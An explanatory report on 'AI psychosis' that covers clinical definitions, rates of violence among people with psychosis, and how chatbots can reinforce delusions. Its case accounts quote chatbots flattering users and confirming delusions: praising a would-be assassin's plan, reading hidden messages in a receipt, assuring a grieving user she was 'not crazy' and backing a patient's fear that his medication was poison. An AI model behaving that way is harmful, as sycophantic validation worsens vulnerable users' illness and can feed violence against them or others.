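# Psychosis and the misuse of AI chatbots: how large the risk of harm to others is and how it is assessed

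## Psychosis, delusions and three ways AI can be involved

Psychosis is a state in which a person loses touch with reality, typically through delusions, hallucinations or disordered thought. Since chatbots such as ChatGPT came into wide use in late 2022, some people have talked to them during psychotic episodes, and a few have gone on to harm someone else or tried to. Psychiatrists, AI companies and the police now have to judge how large the risk of such harm is. Most of the people they assess will never hurt anybody, and many need treatment.

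### What the clinical words mean

Psychosis is a set of symptoms. Ragy Girgis, a Columbia University psychiatrist who studies its early stages, gives the usual clinical definition in the National Academy of Medicine's *What is AI Psychosis?*. A person is psychotic if they have at least one of four kinds of symptom: delusions, hallucinations (perceiving something that is not there), disorganised speech or disorganised behaviour. Schizophrenia, bipolar disorder and delusional disorder can all cause these symptoms, as can drugs, dementia or prolonged lack of sleep.

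Nielsen and Osler (2026) point out in *Rethinking AI Psychosis* that neither the DSM-5, the American diagnostic manual, nor the ICD-11, its World Health Organization counterpart, properly defines psychosis. The ICD-11 only lists features. An older description, "impaired reality testing", suggests that psychosis is either present or absent, but clinicians rarely find it so clear-cut.

A delusion is a fixed false belief that a person holds against clear evidence and that their culture does not explain. The condition about culture excludes ordinary religious belief. Whether a belief is fixed depends on the person's conviction, which Girgis describes as a scale that researchers rate from 0 to 6. Only a 6 counts as fully delusional, so someone who is 99% sure that the neighbours are filming them has what clinicians call an attenuated delusion. Girgis adds that psychosis becomes irreversible once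 conviction is complete, though medication can control it. That looks too strong as a general rule, because the ICD-11 recognises acute and transient psychotic disorder, in which delusions start suddenly and clear up within weeks or even days. Nielsen and Osler suspect that many of the reported chatbot cases are of this kind.

Severe mental illness is a broader and looser term than psychosis, covering schizophrenia-spectrum disorders, bipolar disorder and other conditions that seriously impair daily life. The American Psychiatric Association's *What is Serious Mental Illness* uses a closely related category, serious mental illness, which is defined by impairment and includes severe depression. It puts 14.6 million US adults in this category in 2024, or 5.6% of the total, and 43% of them work full-time. The Treatment Advocacy Center's *Lack of consensus on definition of “SMI” within research*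 reserves "severe" for a shorter list of diagnoses, in which depression counts only if it has psychotic features. Under the broader definition, a person with severe depression and no delusions has a severe mental illness but is not psychotic. Someone who is deluded for a week after taking a drug is psychotic but may have no lasting illness. A rate of violence measured among people with severe mental illness therefore does not carry over to people with psychosis, or vice versa.

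### Who can still make a plan

Harming someone usually requires some ability to organise one's actions, which varies greatly between psychotic states. People with delusional disorder often retain much of this ability. Under the DSM-5-TR criteria, as given in Medscape's *Delusional Disorder*, the person has one or more delusions lasting at least a month and has never met the criteria for schizophrenia. Apart from the effects of the delusion, their functioning is not markedly impaired and their behaviour is not obviously odd. Such a person can hold down a job while being convinced that a colleague is poisoning them. According to the Merck Manuals' *Delusional Disorder*, people with the persecutory type may repeatedly appeal to courts and government agencies, and may become violent in retaliation for the imagined persecution.

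The evidence shows only that thinking and functioning are often intact in delusional disorder. De Diego Ruiz, González González and Martínez Díaz-Caneja (2021), in *A systematic review of cognition and functionality in delusional disorder*, note that the assumption that they are intact lacks empirical validation. The review *Delusional disorder and its differentiation from schizophrenia* reports firmer conviction and less disorganisation in delusional disorder than in schizophrenia, but also that some patients later receive a schizophrenia diagnosis.

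In disorganised psychosis, speech drifts from topic to topic and behaviour lacks purpose, which makes a plan with several steps hard to form and even harder to follow. Mania is a separate state of abnormally high mood and energy, with little sleep and racing thoughts, and is most often part of bipolar disorder. It can occur with or without delusions, and people with mania tend to act quickly and on impulse.

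A diagnosis does not show what a person is capable of. People with schizophrenia can have highly organised delusions. *The specificity of the Threat/Control-Override concept in schizophrenia* covered 110 forensic homicide offenders, 78 of whom had schizophrenia-spectrum disorders. Of those 78, 57 had a systematic delusion, meaning one with a worked-out internal logic, at the time of the offence. Because the sample included only homicide offenders, this figure cannot show how many people with systematic delusions become violent.

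The chatbot cases reported in the press and journals tend towards the organised end of psychosis. Au Yeung, Morrin and colleagues (2026), in *An Echo Chamber of One*, reviewed the published accounts and found few hallucinations and little classic thought disorder or purposeless behaviour. The accounts describe people who organised their behaviour around the chatbot at the expense of sleep, work and other people.

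### Subject, reinforcer, tool

AI can enter a psychotic episode in three ways, and they call for quite different responses.

AI can be the subject of the delusion, as when a person believes that an AI controls them. They need not use a chatbot to believe this. *Technology-Themed Persecutory and Related Presentations of Delusions in the Digital Age* describes patients who felt that their phones or social media platforms were reading their thoughts, or picking out posts to harass them. Delusions about technology go back at least to 1810, the date of one of the earliest detailed records of what looks like schizophrenia. It concerns James Tilly Matthews, who believed that a machine he called an "air loom" was influencing him. Carlbring and Andersson (2025), in *AI psychosis is not a new threat*, trace the same pattern through radio, television and the internet.

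A chatbot can also reinforce a delusion when its replies confirm the belief and add to it. Stein-Erik Soelberg, a 56-year-old former technology executive in Connecticut, believed that his mother was plotting against him. *Characterizing the spiral* (Augustin, Pollak and Morrin, 2026) cites press reports that he asked ChatGPT to scan a Chinese food receipt for hidden messages. The reply began "Great eye" and listed supposed references to his mother, intelligence agencies and a demonic sigil. In August 2025 he killed his mother and then himself.

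The usual explanation for replies like these is sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. It comes partly from training on human ratings, because raters tend to prefer answers that match what they already believe.

The third role is as a tool for carrying out a harmful act. For example, a man who is certain that a neighbour is poisoning his water might ask a chatbot only where the neighbour works and when the shift ends. He never mentions the delusion, and a sane person with a grudge could have typed the same questions. The relevant measure in this role is uplift, the increase in a person's ability to cause harm that comes from using an AI system rather than other available means. If a search engine would have given him the same information in a minute, the uplift is close to zero, however bad the outcome.

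The case of Jaswant Singh Chail, who went to Windsor Castle with a crossbow in 2021 intending to kill Queen Elizabeth II, involved all three roles. He regarded a chatbot on the companion app Replika as his girlfriend and asked it whether they would meet after death, so the AI was part of his beliefs. It also reinforced them, replying that his plan was "very wise" and that it was "impressed" that he was an assassin, as Nielsen and Osler recount. He tried to use it as a tool as well. Prosecutors described him asking how he could reach the royal family and being told this was "not impossible". The reply encouraged him but gave no method, so the chatbot appears to have provided almost no practical help, whatever its effect on his resolve.

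John Torous, a Harvard psychiatrist who treats psychosis, and two co-authors sort cases differently, by whether the AI was a catalyst, amplifier, co-author or object, as he explains in the Harvard Gazette's *What to make of 'AI psychosis'?* (2026). Their "object" is the subject role. "Amplifier" and "catalyst" are both forms of reinforcement, and differ in whether the person already had a psychotic illness. A "co-author" develops a story with the user that leads towards risky action, and Torous's example is Chail. The scheme has no category for a chatbot that only supplies an address, which is reasonable because it classifies psychotic phenomena rather than crimes.

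Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, applied these categories to patient records at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. In 28 patients, AI featured in a delusion but the records showed no chatbot use. In another 28, chatbot use had made psychosis worse, and the raters classed 18 as amplifier cases, six as object, three as catalyst and none as co-author. The numbers are small and depend on what clinicians happened to write down, but a developer monitoring conversations would probably never have come across the half of these patients who had no recorded chatbot use.

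### Harm to the user and harm to others

Most of the reported harm is to the users themselves. People have stopped taking medication, lost jobs and marriages, or died by suicide. Girgis thinks the most common case, which the press seldom covers, is a person with an established psychotic disorder who stops taking their medication after talking to a chatbot and relapses. Much of the detail about the suicides comes from lawsuits. The parents of sixteen-year-old Adam Raine allege that ChatGPT acted as a "suicide coach" for their son.

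Danish researchers found similar evidence in the records of about 54,000 people with diagnosed mental illness. More than 180 notes mentioned chatbots. The Medical Republic's *Paranoid?* reports that the harm the researchers identified, in dozens of cases, was a worsening of the patients' own symptoms.

Harm to others is the rarer outcome, and it needs separate treatment because evidence about self-harm is of little use in assessing it. It is rarer partly because of the content of the delusions. According to Au Yeung and colleagues, the delusions in the cases published so far are more often grandiose than persecutory. People believe, for example, that they have a spiritual mission, that the machine is conscious or that they are in a romance with the chatbot. According to earlier research summarised in *When severe violence becomes a script*, delusions are most strongly linked to violence when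 they are persecutory and come with anger or a sense of threat. A man who thinks he has woken a sentient being inside ChatGPT may be in serious trouble without being a danger to others.

The two harms sometimes occur together, as they did in Soelberg's case. The Danish psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard considers this one of the two most extreme cases the press has reported, and says in Aarhus University's *Professor sees urgent need for research on AI chatbots* that consequences are "very, very rarely that severe".

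### The argument over a name

In an August 2023 editorial in *Schizophrenia Bulletin*, when there was still little to report, Østergaard suggested that chatbots might bring on delusions in people already prone to psychosis. According to PsyPost's *ChatGPT psychosis*, he based this partly on the "cognitive dissonance" of talking to something that seems alive while knowing it is a machine. He also thought the obscurity of the technology left room for paranoid explanations. By his own account, the idea began as a gut feeling. He has since said that he is personally "quite certain" of a causal link, but that his opinion is "quite uninteresting" until someone tests it.

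The press adopted the term "AI psychosis" in 2025. No diagnostic manual contains it, and many of the specialists who study the phenomenon dislike it. After reading the coverage, Torous expected a wave of patients in his clinic but did not see one. He complains that any case involving AI now gets the label, which obscures the few cases in which a chatbot may really have been the trigger.

Several researchers, including a group at King's College London, prefer the term "AI-associated delusions" for delusions that begin or worsen alongside heavy chatbot use. This term is more accurate because the case reports mostly describe delusions, with the other symptoms of psychosis largely missing, and because "associated" leaves open whether the chatbot caused them. Augustin and colleagues use the term more narrowly, only for false beliefs that a user and chatbot build up together over sustained interaction.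 Kumari and Otermans (2026) keep the popular wording in *Chatbot psychosis* and note that no diagnostic system recognises it.

Nielsen and Osler make the fullest case against the popular label. A conviction that the neighbours are spying can occur in schizophrenia, delusional disorder and Alzheimer's disease, and nobody treats these as one illness just because the belief is the same. They argue that it is equally mistaken to group patients because their delusions mention AI. They object even more to "AI-induced psychosis", which they compare to "job loss psychosis". Given how many people use chatbots, they argue, clinics would probably be seeing far more psychosis if chatbots could produce it in healthy people. They concede, however, that an alarming name is useful because it keeps public pressure on the companies.

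Chatbots could have triggered psychosis in some of the Vanderbilt patients, but the records fit at least as well with chatbots worsening an illness that was already under way. Of the 28 patients whose psychosis had worsened with chatbot use, 17 were in their first psychotic episode, a much higher share than in the comparison groups, which might suggest that chatbots were the trigger. However, 25 of the 28 had taken psychiatric medication at some point, and the raters considered only three to have been previously healthy.

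In their August 2026 paper, Au Yeung and colleagues discuss whether the condition should become a separate diagnosis. In favour, they argue that a recognised diagnosis would prompt clinicians to ask about chatbot use, give researchers shared criteria and let regulators log cases much as they log the side effects of medicines. They also think the cases look different from ordinary psychosis in some respects. People with schizophrenia may feel that an outside force controls them against their will, whereas these users gladly hand their decisions over to the chatbot.

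Their arguments against the label are that existing diagnoses may already cover the cases, that dramatic stories are the ones that get published, and that nobody has good figures on the many heavy users who come to no harm. A label built around psychosis could also hide other problems that chatbots may aggravate, such as eating disorders or compulsive reassurance-seeking. They reach no verdict and call first for an agreed working definition. Any estimate of danger to others also needs one, because if "AI psychosis" can mean a bad week, a manic episode or an infatuation with a companion app, the police and the companies can learn almost nothing from a count of people who have it about how many might be violent.

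## How often people with psychosis are violent

Psychiatrists were studying violence by people with psychosis long before chatbots existed, and nearly all of their figures concern people with a diagnosed disorder such as schizophrenia. The figures are therefore only a rough guide to chatbot users who become deluded and never see a doctor, but they are still the best starting point for estimating how many such users might hurt others.

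### Three numbers that are easy to confuse

A group's relative risk is how many times more likely its members are to be violent than other people. Its absolute risk is the proportion of its members who are violent over a given period. The group's share of all violence depends on its size as well as its relative risk, so a small group with a high relative risk can still account for very little of it.

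Suppose a city has 100,000 adults, 1% of whom have a psychotic disorder. Suppose also that 1% of the other adults are violent in a given year, and that adults with psychosis are four times as likely to be. Then 990 adults without psychosis and 40 with it are violent that year. The absolute risk for those with psychosis is 4%, so 96% of them are not violent that year. People with psychosis make up 40 of the 1,030 violent adults, or about 3.9%.

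Ten of those 40 would have been violent anyway, at the ordinary rate of 1%. To leave them out, epidemiologists calculate the population attributable fraction, which is the share of violence that would disappear if the group's risk fell to that of everyone else. If p is the proportion of the population in the group and RR is the relative risk, the fraction is:

p(RR − 1) / (1 + p(RR − 1))

In the example this is 0.03 divided by 1.03, or about 2.9%. The formula treats all of the extra risk as an effect of the illness. If poverty or drug use explains part of it, curing the psychosis would prevent a smaller share of the violence.

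### What the large studies found

Before 1990 most researchers counted violent acts among hospital patients or mental illness among prisoners. They could not work out a rate for the community, because doctors and courts had selected the people in these groups. *Mental illness and reduction of gun violence and suicide* (Swanson, McGinty and colleagues, 2015) describes the first large study to avoid this problem, the Epidemiologic Catchment Area study. Interviewers asked about 10,000 adults from randomly chosen households in Baltimore, St Louis and Los Angeles whether they had hit, pushed or kicked anyone, or used a weapon to harm or threaten someone. They also assessed each person for mental disorders and substance misuse. Serious mental illness without substance misuse roughly tripled the risk of violence over a year, but removing that extra risk would have reduced violence overall by only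 4% (the attributable fraction).

A later survey of 32,653 Americans found less violence overall but a similar ratio. Both surveys counted major depression as a serious mental illness, so neither gives a rate for psychosis specifically.

Fazel, Gulati and colleagues (2009), in *Schizophrenia and Violence*, pooled 20 studies from 11 countries, covering 18,423 people with schizophrenia or other psychoses and 1.7 million people from the general population. The pooled odds ratio for violence, which is close to the relative risk when an outcome is rare, was 4.0 for men and 7.9 for women. The ratio is higher for women because few women in the general population are violent. It does not mean that women with psychosis are more violent than men with psychosis. In the six studies that counted individual crimes, the attributable fraction ranged from 3.2% to 9.9%.

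| Source | Group and outcome | With the disorder | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catchment Area study, in Swanson and colleagues | Serious mental illness, no substance misuse; any violence in a year | 7% | 2% |
| Later US survey, in Swanson and colleagues | Serious mental illness, no substance misuse; any violence in a year | 2.9% | 0.8% |
| Later US survey, in Swanson and colleagues | Serious mental illness with substance misuse; any violence in a year | 10.0% | 0.8% |
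| Fazel and colleagues | Psychosis; any violence, over varying periods | 9.9% | 1.6% |
| Fazel and colleagues | Psychosis; homicide, over varying periods | 0.3% | 0.02% |

Daniel Whiting, Seena Fazel and others updated this work in *JAMA Psychiatry* in 2022, with 24 studies from 15 countries and more than 50,000 patients. Medicom's *Schizophrenia tied to increased risk of violence perpetration* reports the new odds ratios as 4.5 for men and 10.2 for women. The researchers also calculated absolute risks over 35 years, which were less than one in four for men and less than one in 20 for women, according to Oxford Sparks' *Review highlights risk factors associated with violence in schizophrenia* (2022). The figure for men looks high beside the annual rates because it covers most of an adult life. It comes from official records, which miss unreported violence.

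Rates of violence vary widely with where researchers recruit patients. In meta-analyses cited by Swanson and colleagues, the proportion who had been violent was 8% among outpatients in treatment, 23% among people arriving at psychiatric emergency services and 36% among involuntarily committed patients. Violence is one of the reasons people are taken to an emergency department or committed, so the higher figures do not represent everyone with psychosis.

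The pooled ratios probably overstate the effect of the illness itself. Fazel and colleagues point out that all but three of their studies counted violence before diagnosis as well as after it. The ratio for men fell from 4.0 to 2.9 under a model that gives large studies more weight, and to 2.0 in the four studies that adjusted for social background. A Swedish study found a ratio of 1.8 when it compared people with schizophrenia with their unaffected siblings, who share much of their upbringing and many of their genes.

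### Drugs, alcohol and neighbourhoods

People with psychosis are much more likely to be violent if they also misuse drugs or alcohol. Fazel and colleagues found an odds ratio for violence of 8.9 for people with both psychosis and a substance problem, and 2.1 for people with psychosis alone. Men with both were about as likely to be violent as men who misused drugs or alcohol without having psychosis, so psychosis did not seem to add to their risk.

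The MacArthur Violence Risk Assessment Study, the best-known American study of patients, had similar results. In the mid-1990s its researchers followed more than 1,000 people for a year after they left psychiatric hospitals, and interviewed the patients and their relatives about violence. Patients who did not misuse substances were no more violent than randomly chosen neighbours from the same districts. Swanson and colleagues caution that many of the patients lived in poor, high-crime areas, which may have masked any effect of the illness. Swanson's own study of 802 outpatients in five American states found an annual rate of violence of about 2%, the same as in the general population, among those who had no substance problem, had never suffered violence and had no exposure to it in their neighbourhood.

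Psychosis can lead to violence indirectly. Some people start drinking or taking drugs to dull their symptoms, and some live in a poor area because they lost a job through their illness. In these cases, substance misuse or living in a poor area is part of how the illness leads to violence, so a study that adjusts for it removes some of the effect being measured. For this reason, Fazel and colleagues chose not to adjust their main estimate for substance misuse.

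Most attempts to isolate the effect of the illness give a relative risk of around two, although one Swedish estimate for schizophrenia without substance misuse was only 1.2. With a relative risk of two, the attributable fraction in the city example drops from 2.9% to about 1%. Swanson and colleagues cite attributable fractions of 20% to 25% for alcohol and drug use disorders and about 20% for personality disorders. A government that wanted to reduce violence in general would achieve more by treating addiction than by concentrating on psychosis.

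### Whether delusions lead to violence

A chatbot that reinforces a delusion can make the user more dangerous only if the belief itself contributes to violence. Two studies of people who killed or tried to kill suggest that it does, but they can't show how much delusions raise the risk, because neither counted the deluded people who hurt nobody. Räsänen, Ojansuu and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic review of stranger homicides by psychotic individuals*, describe Finnish research on 125 killers with schizophrenia, of whom 93% had delusions or hallucinations at the time and 66% had a psychotic motive. In an Australian sample of people who had killed or tried to kill, 97% were deluded or hallucinating, but all of them had been found not guilty because of mental illness, so a high figure was almost inevitable.

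Studies that follow patients forward in time have found much less evidence of a link between psychotic symptoms and violence. Using the MacArthur data, Paul Appelbaum, Pamela Clark Robbins and John Monahan reported in 2000 that patients with delusions were no more likely than other patients to be violent over the following year. In *Systematic review of risk factors for violence in psychosis* (2025), Lagerberg, Lambe and colleagues pooled only studies that measured a risk factor before the violence. Overall scores for positive symptoms, which include delusions and hallucinations, showed no clear relationship with violence. The odds ratio was 1.12, but the margin of error ran from 0.45 to 2.82, so the result is compatible with either no effect or a large one.

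Jeremy Coid and colleagues studied how 458 people in London with a first episode of psychosis felt about their beliefs. They found, as Swanson and colleagues report, that anger accounted for the connection between delusions and violence. The beliefs involved were mainly about persecution, being spied on and conspiracy. This suggests that a man who believes his neighbour is poisoning him is more likely to be violent if he is furious about it than if he is frightened or resigned.

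In 2014 Simone Ullrich, Robert Keers and Coid reanalysed the MacArthur data and found a similar pattern, but only when they compared delusions and violence within the same period of weeks. This explains much of the disagreement. Delusions change and anger fades, so a belief reported at one interview does little to predict what the person will do months later. An overall symptom score also groups someone who believes he is the Messiah with someone who thinks his family wants him dead. When Lagerberg and colleagues analysed paranoia separately, the odds ratio was 3.07, but there were only two small samples and the result could have been due to chance.

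Experts still disagree about whether psychosis causes violence. Fazel told Medicom that there is now good evidence that believing one is being persecuted or is about to be attacked can cause violence. Ronald Pies, an emeritus professor of psychiatry at the State University of New York, said in The Hospitalist that it would be wrong to read the 2022 review as showing that schizophrenia in itself makes people violent. These statements are compatible, because Fazel was talking about particular symptoms and Pies about a diagnosis. Ryland (2024), in *Understanding violence in the context of psychosis*, thinks that combinations of symptoms may matter more than any single one. The combination with the most support is a persecutory belief and anger, but the evidence comes from observing patients, who may have been angry or violent before they became deluded.

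### Past violence and untreated illness

The strongest predictors of violence in people with psychosis are mostly the same as in anyone else. Lagerberg and colleagues combined 41 samples totalling 203,297 patients. Previous violence roughly tripled the odds of later violence, and a record of non-violent crime raised them about fourfold. Substance misuse and a personality disorder each more than doubled the odds. Being unemployed, single or homeless made no clear difference. Most of these figures are adjusted for few other factors, and criminal records, drug use and personality disorders tend to occur in the same people, so multiplying the numbers together would not give an individual's risk.

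The odds of violence were about half as high among patients taking antipsychotic medication as among those not taking it. Medication may well be the reason, since it reduces symptoms, but people who accept treatment also see their doctors more often and differ in other ways from people who refuse it.

The risk of homicide by people with psychosis is highest before they first get treatment. Nielssen and Large (2010) pooled ten studies in *Rates of homicide during the first episode of psychosis and after treatment* and found that 38.5% of homicides by people with psychosis took place before any treatment. This was one homicide for every 629 people who developed psychosis, compared with one for every 9,090 treated patients per year. Nielssen and Large put the first rate at 15.5 times the second, but the first covers a whole untreated episode and the second a single year. If people go untreated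 for two years on average, the yearly difference would be about half as large, but still substantial.

Estimates of lesser violence in first episodes of psychosis have fallen. Earlier reviews found that 35% to 39% of patients had committed any violence. *Systematic Review and Meta-analysis* (Youn, Guadagno and colleagues, 2024), which covered 22 studies from the previous two decades with 8,284 patients, found that 13.4% had done so. It found that 2.7% had committed severe violence, meaning an injury that needed hospital treatment or left permanent harm. The rate of any violence was highest, at about 21%, around the time of first contact with services. The spread of specialist services for early psychosis since the older studies may have helped, but the studies define and measure violence so differently that the decline is uncertain.

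Many chatbot users have no psychiatric record. A company or police officer searching medical histories would miss people in a first episode of psychosis, who have no diagnosis yet and are the group with the highest rate of homicide.

### Homicide and the killing of strangers

The odds ratio for homicide is much higher than the modest ratios for other violence. In the five studies that Fazel and colleagues found, people with psychosis had 19.5 times the odds of committing homicide. Their absolute risk was still only 0.3%, the same as for people with substance use disorders. If about 0.5% of the population has schizophrenia and the relative risk is that high, roughly 8% of homicides are attributable to the disorder. Räsänen and colleagues quote a similar estimate, that 6.6% of homicide offenders have schizophrenia.

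The share of homicides committed by mentally ill people can rise without patients becoming more dangerous. Räsänen and colleagues describe figures from New South Wales, where killings by people found not guilty because of mental illness stayed at about 0.1 per 100,000 people a year between 1993 and 2016, while other homicide convictions fell from 1.83 to 0.65 per 100,000. As a result, the first group's share of homicides doubled, from 5.5% in the first half of the period to 11% in the second. In the Chuvash Republic in Russia, however, homicides by people with schizophrenia rose and fell with the general homicide rate, which suggests that social conditions affect both.

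Most victims are people the offender knows. *Psychosis and the Risk of Stranger Homicides* (Ojansuu, Lähteenvuo and colleagues, 2022) examined 414 killings by 389 people with psychosis in Finland between 1980 and 2014. Partners, former partners and relatives made up nearly half of the victims, and only 40, or about 10%, were complete strangers.

Räsänen and colleagues combined 13 studies from around the world and found that 12.7% of psychotic homicide offenders had killed a stranger, compared with 9% in an earlier analysis. The increase may mean little because results ranged from 3.4% in Copenhagen to 38.5% in France, and the French study supplied 42 of the 177 stranger victims. Simply adding up the studies' counts gives about 12 stranger victims per 100 offenders, or about 10 without the French study. Some of the studies may also have counted slight acquaintances as strangers.

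In *Homicide of Strangers by People with a Psychotic Illness*, Nielssen, Bourget and colleagues (2009) calculated that people with a psychotic illness kill one stranger a year for every 14.3 million people in the population. If 1% of the population has a schizophrenia-related psychosis, about one patient in 140,000 kills a stranger in a given year. If the proportion is 0.5%, it is about one in 70,000. According to Ojansuu and colleagues, the studies behind this figure also included attempted homicides, so the true rate of killing would be lower.

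In Finland, however, the rate was more than four times higher, with people with psychosis killing about one stranger a year for every 3.3 million people in the population. Since 3.1% of Finns have a psychotic disorder at some point in their lives, this is roughly one killing a year for every 100,000 people with such a disorder. Ojansuu and colleagues estimate that people with psychosis are three to five times as likely as others to kill a stranger, but that people without psychosis commit nine out of ten such killings. The comparison may exaggerate the difference, because it includes killings by people without psychosis only from 2003 onwards, when homicide in Finland had become less common.

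Nielssen and colleagues also looked closely at 42 offenders from Australia, Canada, Finland and the Netherlands. Twenty-seven of them, or 64%, had never taken antipsychotic medication. More than half of the killings took place in public, and the researchers found no offender who had pursued an unsuspecting victim over time. Carefully planned attacks on a chosen stranger, in which a chatbot might be of practical use, seem to be unusual even within this very small group. The base rate of stranger homicide, meaning how common it is in the whole group before anyone assesses an individual, is so low that Nielssen and colleagues thought assessing known patients would do little to prevent it.

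### Mass shootings and lone-actor terrorism

The attacks that shape public opinion are rarer still. In a 2013 survey cited by Swanson and colleagues, 46% of Americans thought that people with serious mental illness were "far more dangerous" than the general population. In an experiment that same year, participants who read a news story about a mass shooting by a man with mental illness rated people with serious mental illness as more dangerous than did participants who read nothing.

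In *Psychosis and Mass Shootings* (2022), Jillian Peterson, James Densley and colleagues examined 172 people who carried out mass shootings in the United States between 1966 and 2019. They judged that psychosis played no role in 69% of cases, a major role in 11%, and a minor or moderate role in the rest. Psychosis may therefore have contributed in about 53 cases over 54 years, or about one a year. By comparison, around three million Americans have a psychotic disorder, assuming a prevalence of 1%.

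Gary Brucato, Ragy Girgis and colleagues studied a broader set of cases in 2021, covering 1,315 mass murders worldwide since 1900. They found reports of psychotic symptoms at some point in life for 11% of the perpetrators, with 8% among those who used guns and 18% among those who used other methods. Räsänen and colleagues give the lifetime prevalence of psychotic disorders as 2.6% to 4.2%, so psychosis is perhaps three or four times as common among mass murderers as in the population. Still, nearly nine in ten mass murderers have no known history of it. Both databases rely on public records. Reporters look hard for signs of mental illness after a massacre, but they can miss symptoms the killer kept to himself.

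Studies of terrorists show a similar excess, though only among those who act alone. In *A False Dichotomy?* (2015), Emily Corner and Paul Gill compared 119 lone-actor terrorists with members of terrorist groups and found that the lone actors had more than 13 times the odds of a mental illness. About a third of the lone actors had a mental illness, but this includes conditions such as depression. In a 2016 paper on 153 lone actors, Corner, Gill and Oliver Mason found that 8.5% had schizophrenia, several times the rate in the general population. Terrorist groups may turn away recruits who seem unreliable, which would leave more people with severe illness among those who act alone. A history of schizophrenia does not show that a delusion motivated the attack, since a person can be ill and hold an ordinary political grievance.

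### Violence against people with psychosis

People with psychosis are also much more likely than others to suffer violence. *Experiences of violence among people with severe mental illness* (2026) cites a meta-analysis in which people with severe mental illness had five times the odds of suffering physical violence. It also cites a Danish study of more than two million people, which found that the risk of becoming a victim rose after people became mentally ill.

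The Swedish study *Risk of Subjection to Violence and Perpetration of Violence* found that people with psychiatric disorders were three to four times as likely as their unaffected siblings both to suffer violence and to commit it. Campaigners often say that people with mental illness are more likely to be victims than perpetrators, but these relative risks were about equal. After the researchers allowed for substance misuse and personality disorders, schizophrenia no longer predicted becoming a victim, but it was the strongest predictor of committing violence among the diagnoses they studied.

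Often the same patients are both victims and perpetrators of violence. In the review by Lagerberg and colleagues, recent violent victimisation had the strongest association with later violence of any factor measured in at least three samples (odds ratio 5.8). The patients may have been retaliating or expecting another attack, or they may have been living among violent people.

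## How a chatbot can strengthen a delusion

Persecutory beliefs held with anger are the beliefs most clearly linked to violence, so a chatbot could make someone more dangerous by making such a belief firmer or more detailed. Researchers have a plausible account of how this could happen and some evidence from real conversations, although most of the delusions they have studied are grandiose. Nobody has yet shown that a chatbot can cause psychosis in someone who would otherwise have stayed well.

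### The feedback loop, step by step

Most accounts describe a feedback loop in which the user's belief shapes the chatbot's replies, which then strengthen the belief. *Technological folie à deux* (2025), by Sebastian Dohnány and colleagues, calls this "bidirectional belief amplification". The title borrows a psychiatric term for a delusion that two people share. Nielsen and Osler object that in the classic cases a psychotic person passes a delusion to someone close to them who is not psychotic, and a chatbot cannot be psychotic. But Dohnány and colleagues say they use words like "belief" about chatbots only as shorthand, and the loop would work the same way without the comparison.

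The most detailed published example is a 26-year-old woman whom Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues (2025) call Ms A. She worked in medicine, understood how language models function and had never been psychotic. She had depression, anxiety and attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder, for which she took the stimulant methylphenidate. Her brother, a software engineer, had died three years earlier.

The loop often begins with ordinary use, according to Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026) in *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*. Helpful answers build trust, and the user moves on to personal or philosophical subjects, partly because they don't expect a machine to judge them. Ms A started using ChatGPT, then running GPT-4o, after losing 36 hours of sleep while on call. Some of her requests were mundane, but in others she tried to find out whether her brother had left behind an AI version of himself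 that she was "supposed to find".

The chatbot then affirms the idea or adds to it. It agrees because of sycophancy, and it can also invent evidence because language models tend to produce plausible falsehoods. ChatGPT correctly warned Ms A that it could never replace her brother and that a "full consciousness download" was impossible. But after she provided more details about him and urged it to use "magical realism energy", it gave her reason to disregard the warning by producing a long list of traces he had left online and telling her that "digital resurrection tools" were "emerging in real life".

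An encouraged user returns with more conviction and gets a stronger reply. As Ms A grew more certain, ChatGPT wrote, "You're not crazy. You're not stuck. You're at the edge of something." It also wrote that the door was waiting for her to knock again "in the right rhythm", which gave her a reason to keep trying. Several hours later she was in a psychiatric hospital, agitated and talking fast. She believed that ChatGPT was testing her and that she could communicate with her brother.

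Context and memory help a delusion persist. A language model bases each reply on the conversation so far, including its own earlier replies, so once it has agreed that the brother is reachable, that agreement influences what it writes next. In April 2025 OpenAI let ChatGPT draw on a user's past conversations too, so opening a new chat no longer guarantees a fresh start. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* describes users drifting towards delusions over days or weeks, with no single tipping point. Ms A's first episode took about two nights.

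*Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk* (Abesadze, Fernandes and Rubin, 2026) presents the loop as a hypothesis with four parts: a vulnerable person, exposure to a chatbot, validation of a distorted belief, and repetition. Its 35 published sources include clinical cases, but also opinion articles and a student survey.

### What sleep loss, isolation and drugs add

Many people in the early stages of psychosis feel that ordinary things have become strangely important, which psychiatrists call aberrant salience. A leading theory attributes it to excessive activity of dopamine, a brain chemical that stimulants increase and antipsychotic drugs block. The person looks for an explanation of the feeling, and a chatbot will offer one at any hour, as ChatGPT did when Soelberg asked it about his food receipt. Olisaeloka and colleagues suggest that long, solitary conversations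 can themselves encourage this search for hidden meanings, particularly when the user is tired.

Lack of sleep can cause psychotic symptoms by itself, and it can also trigger mania, which reduces sleep further. A chatbot makes it easy to stay up because it replies at any hour. Ms A was already sleep-deprived, taking a stimulant and grieving before the chatbot's first encouraging reply, and her doctors could not separate the effects of these factors.

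People who are isolated lose contact with those who might question their delusions. Palaniyappan and Krishnadas (2026), in *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure*, describe a 19-year-old man with a first episode of psychosis who thought that coded messages in online media were guiding him on a mission. He avoided drinking water in case it dissolved the messages. Six weeks of antipsychotic tablets brought little improvement, and he was spending most evenings alone with a chatbot. According to Abesadze and colleagues' summary of the case, he called it "the only person that understands me", and it supported his fear that the medication was poison. He had been skipping his tablets. He improved after his doctors switched him to a long-acting injection, taught him about his illness and helped him rebuild contact with other people. The chatbot may have harmed him more by undermining his treatment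 than by affecting the delusion itself.

Drug use complicates several of the other published cases. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his thirties whose chatbot appeared to confirm his delusions and contradict his doctors. Abesadze and colleagues include a 41-year-old man who became paranoid while working long hours with AI tools and hardly sleeping. He used cannabis and anabolic steroids and had previously had a drug-induced psychosis.

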